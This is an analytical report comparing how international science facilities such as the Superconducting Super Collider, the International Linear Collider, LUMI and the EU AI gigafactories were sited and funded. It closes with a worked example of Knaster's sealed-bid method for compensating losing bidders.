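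In that interval, the official cost also rose from $5.9 billion to $8.25 billion, and the Soviet Union collapsed during a recession, when Congress was trying to reduce the deficit. Because the cost increase and the end of the Cold War coincided, we can't separate their effects on the votes. But the votes suggest that disappointment over the site was not enough on its own to turn the House against the project.

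Regional resentment may still have influenced how members voted once money was short. *Issues that pushed the SSC’s demise* (Riordan, 2017) describes the House vote as a contest between the old industrial north and the south that had little to do with party. Members from Illinois, Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin thought Texas and Louisiana were getting more than their share of federal spending. Illinois and Michigan had been finalists to host the collider, and Ohio's governor had campaigned for a site.

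John Dingell of Michigan is the most suggestive example. In November 1988, the month Texas won, he and four other Michigan congressmen asked for information about how the department had chosen the site, according to GAO's *Information on Site Selection Process for DOE's Super Collider* (1989). In June 1993 he held a damaging hearing on the project's management. He may not have been acting out of revenge, because the project had real management problems, including its laboratory's lack of a proper system for tracking spending.

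In a poll by the journal Science, most House members who switched sides between 1992 and 1993 gave the deficit as their reason and said they still approved of the collider, according to *A senate victory would turn the tide after house defeat*. The poll isn't conclusive, because a politician would rather cite the deficit than admit to a regional grudge. Newly elected budget-cutters were not solely responsible for the collider's defeat. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) reports that 81 of the 113 new members who took part in the key House vote opposed the collider, but the other members would have stopped it on their own, by more than three to two.

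### Asking for money after the decisions

In January 1991 the Department of Energy set a target of $1.7 billion in foreign contributions, about a fifth of the collider's cost. By then it had chosen the site, and its advisers had insisted on keeping the full collision energy of 40 TeV (trillion electronvolts), nearly three times the LHC's. Other governments could still make components, but it was too late for them to influence the largest decisions.

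By September 1992 the Department of Energy had received about $15 million in foreign contributions, according to *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. Even this figure was generous, because most of it was the estimated discount on work the department was paying for. China, for example, was to build a section of one of the smaller accelerators, which the laboratory estimated would cost $7.7 million at American prices. The department agreed to pay China $3.2 million and counted the other $4.5 million as a Chinese contribution. It counted Russian work the same way. Only India's $1 million came without a payment in return.

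South Korea offered 240 years of staff time, worth about $30 million, because it wanted to train its scientists and engineers, but the department wanted magnets. Korean firms were willing to donate a prototype if the Americans would pay for the production magnets, or at least guarantee them a chance to bid. The department refused both. The House's 1990 bill had made such bargains harder by favouring American suppliers for major components, even though it also required the department to find between 20% and a third of the cost abroad. Europe later agreed to a similar arrangement with Japan over ITER, letting Japanese firms make components that Europe would pay for.

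Western Europe had committed most of its physics money to CERN, so the target depended on Japan. AIP reported that the department hoped for $1,355 million from Japan. Japanese officials told GAO they first needed to see strong support from the administration and Congress, but the House would have been reassured by a large Japanese contribution, so each side was waiting for the other. Every year of delay would have added about $400 million to the cost.

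In early 1993, President Clinton's energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, tried to break the impasse by circulating a draft letter in which Clinton would ask the Japanese prime minister for $1 billion. The National Security Council objected strongly, because the request might suggest that the collider mattered more to the United States than Japanese aid to Russia did. Riordan, who found the memos after their release in 2014, says nobody sent the letter. By June the Energy Department expected only $400 million from abroad, according to GAO's *Federal Research*.

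### How much was the site to blame?

Riordan's main explanation is that the project was too big for one country and that the Reagan administration had launched it as a national one. Its purpose was to restore American leadership in particle physics, so foreign governments could join only as junior partners. *Physics Focus and Fiscal Forces*, written while the project was under way, already argued that the United States should share the management as well as the cost. Japanese officials were also studying at the time whether the collider could become an international project.

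Cas Milner, a physicist who worked on the collider, argues in *Issues that pushed the SSC's demise* (2017) that countries should set up a treaty organisation like CERN before they build another such laboratory in the United States. Without one, he says, Congress could cancel the laboratory in any of some twenty annual votes. He also thinks a conflict between Texas Republicans and Michigan Democrats over General Motors factory closures helped persuade Clinton to withdraw support for the collider. Riordan replies that Clinton did support it, though only lukewarmly.

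The LHC's site was also fixed in advance, yet Japan, Russia, Canada, India, China and the United States all promised contributions, so choosing the site before finding partners cannot fully explain the Super Collider's lack of foreign money. CERN's council secured these promises before giving final approval in 1996, whereas the Americans began building the Super Collider and then looked for contributions. An outside government had less reason to pay for a machine that seemed likely to go ahead anyway, especially if its own scientists expected to have access.

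The Texas site made the collider more expensive. Riordan and colleagues estimate that building a laboratory and assembling its staff from scratch added about $2 billion. Estimates of how much the project could have saved by using Fermilab's physical and other infrastructure range from $495 million to $3.28 billion. Many senior physicists refused to move to Texas, and the laboratory filled posts with engineers from the defence industry, who clashed with the physicists over how to run the project. Stanley Wojcicki, who had chaired the panel that first recommended the collider, later called the choice of an undeveloped Texas site a mistake, according to *Accelerators Beyond The Tevatron?* (2010).

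But subtracting $2 billion from the final estimate of about $11 billion leaves $9 billion, still far more than the $5.9 billion that a senior official had called the limit in 1989. Riordan thinks a collider at Fermilab would have survived, but he has in mind a much smaller one, with half the energy or less, so much of the saving would have come from its smaller size.

The site also affected how widely the benefits were spread. *Congress, Constituency, And Jobs* (Handberg, 2001) compares the collider with the International Space Station, which survived in the House by one vote. NASA had distributed the station's contracts across the country, while members of Congress saw the collider as a project for Texas. *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (2011) instead emphasises the station's agreements with foreign governments. Because the margin was one vote, either the spread of contracts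 or the foreign agreements could have saved the station.

Siting was therefore a contributing cause, because it raised the cost and concentrated the benefits in a state whose political advantages didn't last. In 1988 Texas had the incoming president and the Speaker of the House on its side, and Physics Today judged that Congress was almost sure to provide the money. But a collider that takes a decade to build needs support from several Congresses and probably more than one president.

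### A linear collider in the Kitakami mountains

The International Linear Collider would fire electrons at positrons, their antiparticles, from opposite ends of a straight tunnel. Physicists planned it as a worldwide project from the beginning. An international committee of accelerator laboratories endorsed the technology in 2004, and by 2007 the project had a reference design about 31 km long. Japanese physicists expressed interest in hosting it in 2011, and the international team completed the technical design in 2013. *Modelling electroweak interactions at lepton colliders* (2026) gives this history.

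During the ITER contest, some scientists speculated that the United States would have a better chance of hosting such a collider if Japan got the reactor. Japan lost the reactor and became the proposed host of the collider instead. The preferred site is in the Kitakami mountains, in the Tohoku region of northern Japan. It has good granite, no active faults and room for up to 50 km of tunnel, according to *Comparative evaluation of future collider options* (2025). Engineers also concluded that an earthquake like the magnitude 9 one in 2011 would not prevent operation.

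The difficulty with the International Linear Collider is money. Physicists have expected Japan to pay about half the cost, a share similar to those that ITER's rival bidders offered and that Sweden and Denmark promised for the neutron source. In those cases the hosts volunteered, but the Japanese government has not done so for the collider, although it has never ruled out hosting it.

In December 2018, five years after the design was finished, the Japanese government was still examining the proposal, according to a document from that month reproduced in *Site-specific ILC Detector Installation Plan* (2026). In March 2019 the science ministry said it was not yet ready to declare that Japan would host the collider. The international laboratories nevertheless set up a development team in 2020 and planned a four-year preparatory laboratory. In 2022 a panel appointed by the ministry advised against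 starting the laboratory, and it never began.

As of August 2026, Japan had still made no commitment, and supporters inside and outside the country were trying to revive the project. Laboratories in Japan, Europe, South Korea and the United States have shared the technical work through a network since 2023, and the team revised the cost estimate in 2024, according to *Physics Briefing Book* (2025). Other people have proposed building a version at Fermilab or CERN. CERN's council has chosen a circular collider as its next flagship, which makes a large European contribution to a Japanese machine less likely. The LHC similarly took money that the Americans had wanted for the collider in Texas.

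### Who should promise first?

The United States committed itself to the Super Collider before its partners did, and they did not join. Japan and its potential partners have each waited for the other to commit to the linear collider. A host might hesitate because its partners may not pay their full share. Suppose, hypothetically, that the collider costs €8 billion and is worth €5 billion to Japan. If Japan pays half, it gains €1 billion. But if it starts building and its partners raise only €2 billion, Japan would have to pay €6 billion to finish the machine, and it would lose €1 billion. If those are the only two possible outcomes, Japan should commit only if it thinks the partners are more likely than not to pay in full.

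The partners have little reason to reassure Japan. A government that sets aside money for a collider without a host cannot spend it on anything else and may never get a collider, whereas it loses almost nothing by waiting. The ITER bidders avoided this problem because they were competing for the site and already had partners who had agreed to pay. If another country had bid seriously against Kitakami, Japan might have had to decide sooner. A contest causes trouble, but it at least shows that some government is willing to pay the host's share.

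A host that moves first can still find partners, as Sweden and Denmark eventually did for the neutron source in Lund. They needed a larger share of the money from abroad than the United States did for the Super Collider. But other European governments had helped choose Lund and then joined the design phase, and they had no equivalent machine of their own to pay for. The Super Collider's intended partners had not chosen its site or size, and the Europeans among them were planning a rival machine.

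Governments have not settled which country will take on the host's share of the linear collider's cost and the risk that others won't pay theirs. The choice of Kitakami explains very little of the delay. Nobody has found a serious fault with the site, and moving the collider elsewhere in Japan would leave the government with the same bill. Laboratories can keep improving the components in the meantime, which preserves the design but also lets governments put off the decision, as releasing money for other fusion research did during the dispute over JET.

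## Shared supercomputers: ECMWF, LUMI and the EU's AI gigafactories

No government has agreed to pay the host's share of the linear collider, but many governments want a shared supercomputer. Eighteen EU countries have signed up to help buy time on new AI computing centres, and the EU plans to support at most seven projects.

Computers are easier to share than reactors or telescopes, mainly because people can use them remotely. A chemist who needs neutrons from the European Spallation Source has to get a sample to Lund, but she can run a simulation on LUMI in Finland from her desk. The Spallation Source itself planned to put its data centre in Copenhagen, across the water from its accelerator. A country that loses a contest to host a supercomputer therefore loses the contracts, prestige and legal control, but very little scientific access.

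Partners can also divide a computer's running time in almost any proportion, so a government can buy a 3% share if that is all it wants. Training a large AI model is the exception, because it may need thousands of processors working together for weeks. A twentieth of the processors for a year provides as many processor-hours as the whole machine for 18 days, but only the whole machine can handle the largest jobs.

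The processors also become commercially obsolete within about five years, whereas ITER's members planned to run their reactor for twenty. The partners could choose a new site each time they replace the machine, but the old host would have an advantage because it already has the building, cooling system and grid connection.

The grid connection may be the host's most valuable contribution. The EU wants each of its larger AI centres to have at least 150 megawatts for computing, more than the 120 megawatts of continuous power that ITER's host had to provide. Running at 150 megawatts all year takes about 1.3 million megawatt-hours, so a site where electricity costs €10 less per megawatt-hour would save about €13 million a year.

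### One weather centre in three countries

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes global forecasts for the national weather services of its member states. Its headquarters and supercomputers were in Reading, England, from the 1970s. By the mid-2010s the computer hall had too little room for future machines, and the centre asked its members to offer sites.

In March 2017 ECMWF's council chose Bologna, where the Italian government and the region of Emilia-Romagna had offered to convert part of a disused tobacco factory into a data centre. Britain gave formal notice of leaving the EU in the same month, but ECMWF needed a bigger hall regardless. ECMWF isn't an EU body, Britain remained a full member, and the headquarters stayed in Reading. Forecasts continued to run on the Reading computers until October 2022, when ECMWF switched to the new machine in Bologna.

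Britain's departure from the EU mattered much more to the second contest, which was for offices. The EU pays ECMWF to run two services for Copernicus, its Earth observation programme, one on climate and one on air quality and the atmosphere. If they had stayed in Britain, the staff doing this work would have been outside the EU, in a country that no longer took part in Copernicus. The centre invited offers of a site inside the EU and in December 2020 chose Bonn, where the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia promised a new building and temporary offices until it was finished. Britain did not rejoin Copernicus until the start of 2024.

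ECMWF put its computers where a host had offered space and power and its EU-funded staff where EU law applied, and it kept its headquarters where it had always been. It could split its sites this way because forecasters don't have to be near the computer. ITER's negotiators had also tried to share out headquarters functions, but Japan got little more than some council meetings because most of ITER's staff have to be near the reactor.

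### How LUMI turns money into running time

LUMI is a supercomputer in Kajaani, in central Finland, on the site of a former paper mill that already had a strong power supply. It belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the body through which the EU and European governments buy supercomputers together. The budget was about €200 million. The EU paid half, Finland paid about a quarter, and other countries, including Belgium, Denmark, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland, paid the rest.

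LUMI's partners get running time in proportion to what they paid. If the budget were exactly €200 million, a country that contributed €10 million would get 5% of the time. If LUMI had 10,000 processors, each available for 8,000 hours a year, the country's share would be 4 million processor-hours a year, and it could choose which of its researchers used them. Researchers from all the participating countries can apply for time in the EU's half. If those from the same country won 4% of that half, they would get another 2% of LUMI's total time, bringing the country's share to 7%.

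This rule makes the host premium much smaller than at ITER or Lund. Suppose Finland would have paid €10 million for a machine in Sweden. As host it paid about €50 million, so its premium by the usual calculation was €40 million. But it also received 25% of the computing time instead of 5%, and the extra 20% was worth €40 million at the price its partners paid. Finland overpaid only if its researchers had no good use for the extra time, or if it spent money on the site outside the shared budget. Euratom, by contrast, pays five times as much as Japan towards building ITER but has no right to five times as many experiments.

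### Seven gigafactories

In July 2026 the EU opened a much larger contest for *AI gigafactories*, which are data centres for training and running very large AI models. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes a plan for up to seven projects, expected to be in at least seven member states. Companies will build, own and run the gigafactories, and the EU and national governments will jointly buy computing time.

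EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the projects into two lots. The table gives the number of processors in units of Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip used only as a yardstick. Bidders are supposed to install newer and faster chips, so the actual number of processors could be smaller.

| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
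| EU money per project, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Minimum size, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Further EU money per project, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Minimum power for computing, second phase | 120 MW | 150 MW |

National governments must at least match the EU's money in both phases. If every project gets its maximum, the EU will pay €5 billion and the member states another €5 billion. The organisers hope this will attract more than €20 billion of private investment. The Czech newspaper e15 reports in *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* that the public money was originally meant to be €20 billion, twice the present figure.

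The EU has committed only €1 billion (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*), which covers the first phase: €400 million for lot 1 and €600 million for lot 2. The other €4 billion depends on an EU budget for 2028 to 2034 that governments have yet to agree. In its first phase, a lot 1 project would be about the size of JUPITER, a German supercomputer that EuroHPC JU already has and rates as equivalent to around 24,000 H100s. If the second phase is never funded, the four medium "gigafactories" may stay at that size.

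### What 17% buys

A second limit caps the EU's contribution in each phase at 17% of what the project spends on computing equipment. The consortium must pay for the building, site preparation, general utilities and all running costs.

A lot 2 project would have to spend almost €1.2 billion on equipment to receive the full €200 million in the first phase, and €5.9 billion to receive the full €1 billion over both phases. But EuroHPC JU estimates the total investment at €4 billion to €5 billion or more per gigafactory. If a project cost €5 billion, of which €4 billion was equipment, the EU could pay at most €680 million. If the host state matched that, public money would cover 27% of the investment but would not cover electricity.

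The 34% public share (17% from each side) applies to the cost of computing equipment, but some reports have applied it to a project's total costs. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays that claim, then overcorrects it by saying that public funds cover only the AI chips. In guidance written before the call, EuroHPC JU counted memory, storage, networking, dedicated cooling and software as computing equipment, as well as processors.

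That guidance also let bidders choose between money upfront and payments spread over several years, but the final specifications allow only the second option. After signing the contract, a consortium has up to 18 months to install the equipment. Public payments start when the centre is ready to work and continue for five years, about as long as the equipment takes to lose its value. Sweden and Denmark had to pay for the first years of construction at Lund while they waited for their partners. For a gigafactory, private investors have to cover the early costs, and a government should owe nothing for computing time if its centre never opens.

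The public customers buy hours at a price that has to cover the consortium's electricity, staff, building and profit as well as the equipment, whereas LUMI's partners get a share of the machine equal to their share of the equipment cost. Suppose a lot 2 project has 40,000 processors and charges €2 an hour for each. The €400 million from the EU and the host state would buy 200 million hours, or 40 million a year, enough to keep about 4,600 processors running all the time. That is 11% of the centre. At €1 an hour it would be 23%. Both prices are invented, but the price per hour, on which the bidders also compete, matters as much to the public as the size of the contribution because together they determine how much computing it gets.

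The public customers also cannot count on having the whole machine when they need it. Their work will run alongside that of commercial customers. If a government wants a very large block of processors at once, for example to train a big model, the consortium only has to provide it "on a best-efforts basis".

### Promising money before knowing the site

ITER's partners knew the candidate sites before the host had promised its final share. By contrast, each government had to tell EuroHPC JU how much it would pay for a gigafactory on its territory before the call opened, without knowing who would bid. According to the EuroHPC JU guidance, this promise is binding. The government must pay if a project anywhere in the country wins. If none wins, it owes nothing and may still buy time at a gigafactory elsewhere.

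By the launch, 18 member states had signed the agreement to buy computing time together, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. The signatories include France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Poland, but not the Netherlands, Belgium or Austria.

This arrangement deals with the worst problem of the Super Collider and the linear collider, where the host and its partners each waited for the other to commit. A bidder can look up what its government has promised. The arrangement also prevents much of the bidding that made ITER more expensive. If the governments backing a site offer more than the EU is paying, they normally have to reduce their offers to match. They can pay more for extra computing time, but must then follow the EU's rules on state aid, which restrict subsidies to companies.

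State aid law also explains why governments have no formal part in choosing the winners. If a government could pick the company that received its money, the payment would look like a subsidy. The guidance bars governments from evaluating the bids and from promising money only for a project that stays within their borders. Independent experts score the bids, and EuroHPC JU's governing board makes the award. Governments have representatives on that board, so they stay out of the choice only if the board follows the scores.

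Keeping governments out of the bids themselves is harder. Under the same guidance, governments should not discuss the content of a future bid with a particular consortium. But El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* lists the Spanish and Catalan governments as members of Spain's consortium, along with Banco Santander, Telefónica and others. The published call, which overrides the guidance, allows public bodies to join a consortium. Even so, a consortium that includes the government presumably knows more about the government's plans than its rivals do.

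With the cash contribution more or less fixed, governments can compete by offering other things, above all electricity. ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) reports that on 26 November the Portuguese cabinet declared the country's bid to be of national strategic interest and guaranteed it a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes. That should be comfortably enough for the 150 megawatts of computing that lot 2 requires. The guarantee may also be worth more to a bidder than another €50 million, because a data centre cannot open without a grid connection.

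### One project across a border

A project can have sites in several countries, but no more than one in each. At least one site must eventually reach 75,000 processors. The others can be smaller if they have fast fibre links to the large one and support it, for example with backup or load balancing. To qualify for lot 2, the sites together must reach 100,000 processors.

Splitting a project between countries doesn't bring in more EU money. The EU buys time from each country's site in proportion to the number of processors there. If a lot 2 project starts with 40,000 processors in one country and 10,000 in another, the first site gets €160 million and the second €40 million. Two sites that both reach full size get equal amounts. Governments can also combine their own contributions, for example €120 million from one and €80 million from another.

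Spain and Portugal agreed in March to study a joint bid on equal terms, and as of late November they were still negotiating. Portugal has authorised up to €200 million for computing time at a site in the country between 2027 and 2033, and expects EuroHPC JU to match it in the first phase, according to ABC Color's *Portugal declara de interés estratégico la candidatura a una gigafábrica de IA* (2026). That looks optimistic, because under the specifications €200 million is the EU's whole first-phase contribution to a lot 2 project. If the two countries built equal sites, each would get €100 million. Portugal could receive the full amount only by hosting the entire project.

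TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes a Nordic and Baltic group's plan for linked sites at Oulu in Finland, near Tallinn in Estonia, at Valmiera in Latvia and somewhere in Sweden. If the group bid for lot 2 at the minimum size, one site would hold 75,000 processors and the other three would share 25,000. Under the EU's formula, the country with the main site would then get three-quarters of the money, so the partners still have to settle which country hosts it.

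### The deadline moves again

EuroHPC JU set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for bids. On 22 October, after receiving no bids, it extended the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies competing for hundreds of millions of euros have no reason to submit three weeks early, so the lack of bids isn't strong evidence of a lack of interest.

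The next change, on 5 November, had more to do with governments. The organisers extended the deadline for lot 1 to 4 February 2027 so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and submit their commitments, according to a notice on EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for lot 2 stayed at 3 December. In March, EAIF (2026) had warned in a letter on behalf of industry that the timetable would be difficult for countries that had already settled their 2026 budgets.

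On 25 November EuroHPC JU moved the lot 2 deadline again, from 3 December to 30 December, this time to give bidders longer to prepare. The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027 and construction to begin that year. The choice may come later for the medium-sized projects, because lot 1 bids aren't due until February and experts then have to score them.

On 3 December Presse Augsburg relayed a report in the business daily Handelsblatt that Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos had left a gigafactory bid led by the builder Hochtief. Handelsblatt cited three unnamed insiders, and all three companies declined to comment. Germany wants at least one gigafactory, so losing a bidder would hurt its chances, although others are interested.

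Deutsche Telekom is one of them, but its chief executive, Timotheus Höttges, has set conditions. Bernhard's *Ausverkauft* reports his complaint that the tender would leave too much of the capacity idle. Telekom is already spending almost €250 million to expand its own AI centre in Munich to 20 megawatts, because the first stage sold out. Germany evidently has some demand for AI computing, but it is less clear whether there is enough to fill a centre six or seven times that size, which is a reasonable concern for a company that has to sell most of the computing time itself.

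Fakti.bg's informants share this worry, and say that few European companies want to rent processors to train their own models. The tender requires an equal split between tools for developers and ready-made AI services, but only for the time that public customers buy in lot 1. A consortium can sell the rest of its capacity however it likes. The informants misread the rule as requiring an equal split between training models and running them, and object that the market is closer to 30% training and 70% running. The developers' half can include running models as well as training them.

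The delays resemble the six-year wait for binding pledges at Lund, but EuroHPC JU is asking for commitments before the award. This delays the contest, but it should shorten the wait for money after the winners have started to build.

### Why seven?

There are decent technical reasons for the EU to spread its money across several sites, as it has done, rather than concentrate it on one or two enormous ones. At full size the seven projects would need at least 930 megawatts for computing, and few places in Europe could supply that through a single connection in the next few years. The Nordic and Baltic group argues that having several sites lets it use different sources of low-carbon power, build where capacity is available and keep working if one site fails. Most customers will also never need 100,000 processors at once. A hospital running an existing model, or a small company adapting one,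 would do just as well with a fraction of a medium-sized centre.

Sensitive public data is another reason to have a site in each country. The Portuguese government says that a centre at home would let it keep its most sensitive data under national control. This is a legal argument, and it is weaker inside the EU than elsewhere because every gigafactory must keep its operational data in the EU and under the jurisdiction of a member state. A government may still prefer its own courts to those of another member state.

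The political explanation better fits how the number of funded sites changed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the Commission had expected four or five interested groups and received 77 proposals covering 60 places, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU then raised the number of funded sites to seven because of the strong interest. No change in the size of AI models called for seven sites. Virkkunen also linked the extension for lot 1 to plans for smaller gigafactories, which some countries still had to fit into their budgets. A smaller centre needs less matching money, so more governments can afford to host one.

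The funding rules also favour having more sites. A government's binding promise of funding covers only a site on its own territory, so fewer sites would mean less national money, even if the total computing power stayed the same.

A single government paying for everything would probably also build several data centres, for power supply and resilience. It would be much less likely to put them in seven different countries, or to allow only one per country within a project. So the reasons for having more than one site are mostly technical, but the number of sites and their locations are mostly political choices.

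The political part of the decision does less harm than it would for the Einstein Telescope, because each gigafactory can work without the others. But the EU gives up scale in the short run. At 17% of equipment costs, the €1 billion it has committed would cover its share of €5.9 billion of equipment, which is more than the estimated cost of a complete gigafactory, so it could have funded its share of one full-size centre without waiting for the next budget. Instead it will help to start seven, none of which has to be larger than 40,000 processors until more money arrives.

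That single centre would have needed another €1 billion from national governments, most of which would have been paying for a machine in another country. They might have paid, since they would have received computing time in return, as LUMI's partners do. But seven half-built gigafactories will also have more supporters than one when governments negotiate the 2028 budget. The American space station, with contracts spread across the country, survived in Congress by a single vote, and the Commission may be counting on similarly broad support.

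## What the cases share and how a site price could be set

The AI gigafactories and the Einstein Telescope still have no sites, but enough of the other contests have ended to allow a comparison. In the table, the time to decide runs from the first offers or the call for sites to the final choice, except for the Square Kilometre Array, where it starts with the shortlist. The host's share refers to construction. A dash means there is no reliable figure or the question has not arisen.

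| Case | Bidders | Time to decide | Host's share | What losers received | Who bore overruns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | 4 sites, then 2 | 4 years | 45.5% | Japan: joint projects, contracts, posts. Spain: an agency headquarters | Mostly the host | Unfinished; research due in 2034 |
| ESRF X-ray source | 8 sites | 4 years | 68%, with Germany | Germany: a wind tunnel | – | Built |
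| CERN 300 GeV | 22 sites, then 5 | About 6 years | – | No rival site won | – | Full energy in 1976 |
| JET | Several, then 2 | Almost 2 years | 10% on top of ordinary share | None reported | – | Built |
| European Spallation Source | 3 | About 3 years | 47.5%, two hosts | Spain: component work it pays for | All members; users, through cuts | Unfinished; users due in 2028 |
| Square Kilometre Array | 4, then 2 | 6 years | – | Both finalists host a part | Users, through a smaller design | Split |
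| Super Collider | 43 proposals | 21 months | 11% (Texas) | None reported | US government | Cancelled in 1993 |
| International Linear Collider | 1 candidate | No decision | About 50% expected | – | – | No host |
| ECMWF computers | – | – | – | Britain kept the headquarters | – | Running in Bologna |
| Einstein Telescope | 3 | Open | – | – | – | Choice due in 2027 |
| AI gigafactories | 77 early proposals | Open | Up to 17% of equipment | Can buy time elsewhere | Private owners | Awards due in 2027 |

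The number of bidders does not explain how long a decision took. The US Department of Energy dealt with 43 proposals in 21 months because it could choose alone. ITER's partners spent almost as long on two sites because they had to agree unanimously.

The host's share seems to depend on who else is paying. At JET and the Super Collider, a shared budget covered most of the cost and the host added about a tenth. For ITER and the neutron source in Lund, each government decided its own contribution, and the hosts paid nearly half. Whether the site already had a laboratory explains less of the difference, since Cadarache had one and the Texas site did not.

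Compensation for the losing bidders in the table came as a second facility, a headquarters, research projects or work on components, never as cash. Japan, which could block the decision, got far more than Spain did in the neutron source contest.

The table includes these eleven cases because they were large, contested and well documented. It leaves out projects whose partners quietly agreed on a site, and most of those that collapsed before anyone offered one. The cases also span sixty years and several kinds of organisation, so even a pattern without exceptions could be a coincidence. They are not enough to conclude, for example, that compensation makes a project succeed. The states that lost the contest for the Super Collider apparently got none, but rising costs or the lack of foreign money could have ended the project anyway. ESFRI drew a similar lesson from its own three main cases and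 told negotiators to "beware of generalised 'Guidelines'".

### Knaster's sealed bids

The partners in these contests had no method for working out what the site was worth and who should receive the money. Mathematicians have a method for a related problem, in which several people have equal claims to something they cannot divide. The Polish mathematician Bronisław Knaster proposed it in the 1940s. MacTutor's *Knaster* explains it with the example of three children who inherit one car.

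Each partner submits a sealed bid stating what the object is worth to it, and the highest bidder gets the object. Each of the *n* partners is entitled to a *fair share* equal to 1/*n* of its own bid. The highest bid is always at least as large as the sum of the fair shares, and the partners divide any surplus equally.

Suppose six partners have equal claims to a site. Partner A values hosting at €900 million, Partner B at €600 million and the other four at zero. Each value is what the partner would gain if it hosted the facility rather than another partner, before any compensation.

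A's fair share is 900 ÷ 6 = €150 million, B's is 600 ÷ 6 = €100 million, and the others' are zero. The shares total €250 million. A's bid exceeds this by 900 − 250 = €650 million, so each partner gets another 650 ÷ 6 = €108.3 million.

| € million | Bid | Fair share | Part of surplus | Total due | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (host) | 900 | 150 | 108.3 | 258.3 | Pays 641.7 |
| B | 600 | 100 | 108.3 | 208.3 | Receives 208.3 |
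| Each of the other four | 0 | 0 | 108.3 | 108.3 | Receives 108.3 |

A is due €258.3 million but receives a site worth €900 million, so it pays the difference of €641.7 million. The other five partners receive that same amount in total (208.3 + (4 × 108.3) = 641.7), so the procedure needs no outside money and leaves no surplus. If the bids are honest, every partner also gets at least a sixth of what it thinks the site is worth.

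### Lower bills and a payment to the rival

A's €642 million consists of a host premium and a side payment. If the facility costs €3 billion, equal shares would be €500 million each. A could pay a host premium of €541.7 million on top of its share into the construction budget, which would cut each of the other five partners' shares by €108.3 million, to €391.7 million. B benefits from the premium as much as each of the four partners that never wanted the site. A then pays B the remaining €100 million directly as the side payment.

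So 84% of A's money lowers everyone else's bill, and 16% goes to its rival, B. This side payment is one-sixth of B's bid because B had one-sixth of the claim. It isn't meant to cover the full €600 million B would have gained as host, since B never owned the site.

The ITER deal both lowered the other partners' bills and compensated Japan, the losing bidder. Under the terms of June 2005, before India joined, Euratom was to pay half of an estimated €4.7 billion and the other five partners a tenth each. An equal share would have been €783 million, so Euratom was to pay €1,567 million more than that and each other partner €313 million less. Euratom also promised €339 million for the joint projects in Japan. Of these two sums combined, 82% lowered the other partners' bills and 18% was for the projects in Japan.

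Knaster's procedure would have produced the same payments for one pair of bids, about €2.0 billion from Japan and about €2.7 billion from Europe. Japan's side payment of €339 million would be a sixth of its bid, and Europe's bid would have to be that large to generate the savings the other partners received.

Japan's real offers suggest that the first figure is reasonable. As host, Japan would have paid about €1.8 billion more than it owed as the loser, and it reportedly offered another €750 million later. That suggests a value between €1.8 billion and €2.5 billion. However, neither government expected to pay its offer unless it won, and both had reasons to bluff. ESFRI called Japan's compensation high and "a burden for the ITER-Project". By Knaster's standard, the compensation was about right at face value and perhaps low, since equipment worth €339 million on paper may have been worth much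 less to Japan.

The negotiators reached these terms differently. According to ESFRI, the four countries without a site in the final contest agreed to accept whatever Europe and Japan chose, so only the two bidders had to settle the compensation. A rival gains from this arrangement. If A and B were the only claimants in the example, their fair shares would be €450 million and €300 million, the surplus would be €150 million, and B would receive €375 million instead of €208 million. The other four would get nothing. ITER's non-bidders could leave the negotiation to the bidders because each bidder was already offering to pay about half the cost.

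### Why bidders would misstate their values

A would like to bid less than €900 million, because it saves about 69 cents for every euro it takes off its bid, as long as it still outbids B. If it bids €650 million, it pays €468 million for the same site.

B has the opposite incentive, to overstate its value. *The Shapley Value in the Knaster Gain Game* (Briata, Dall'Aglio and colleagues, 2016) shows that a losing bidder that does this gains (*n* − 1)/*n*² of the exaggeration, while every other partner loses 1/*n*² of it. With six partners, B gains about 14 cents for each euro of exaggeration and each other partner loses about 3 cents. By claiming €800 million instead of €600 million, B would collect €236 million instead of €208 million.

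Exaggerating is risky for B because it might win. If it wins with a bid of €950 million, it pays €685 million for a site it values at €600 million. If A understates its value and bids €650 million while B exaggerates and bids €700 million, B gets the site although A values it more. Compared with honest bidding, B ends up €112 million worse off, A €71 million and each of the others €29 million.

A bidder that knows nothing about its rival's value therefore takes a risk if it misstates its own. But governments negotiating over a large facility usually know a lot about each other. They can read parliamentary debates and budget papers, and they watch earlier offers rise. A government that is confident of losing can exaggerate its value with little risk.

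Groups can manipulate the result with less risk. Briata and colleagues show that a group does best when its members tell one another their true values and all bid the highest. Suppose two of the four uninterested partners join B and also bid €600 million. The three then collect €100 million more between them, while A and the two partners outside the group lose €33 million each. If A turned out to value the site at less than €600 million, one of the three would win it, but B could take it over at a price it was willing to pay. With a real facility, the two extra bidders would each need a believable site, which an independent inspection before the bidding would make harder to fake.

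### Dividing an asset when values are secret

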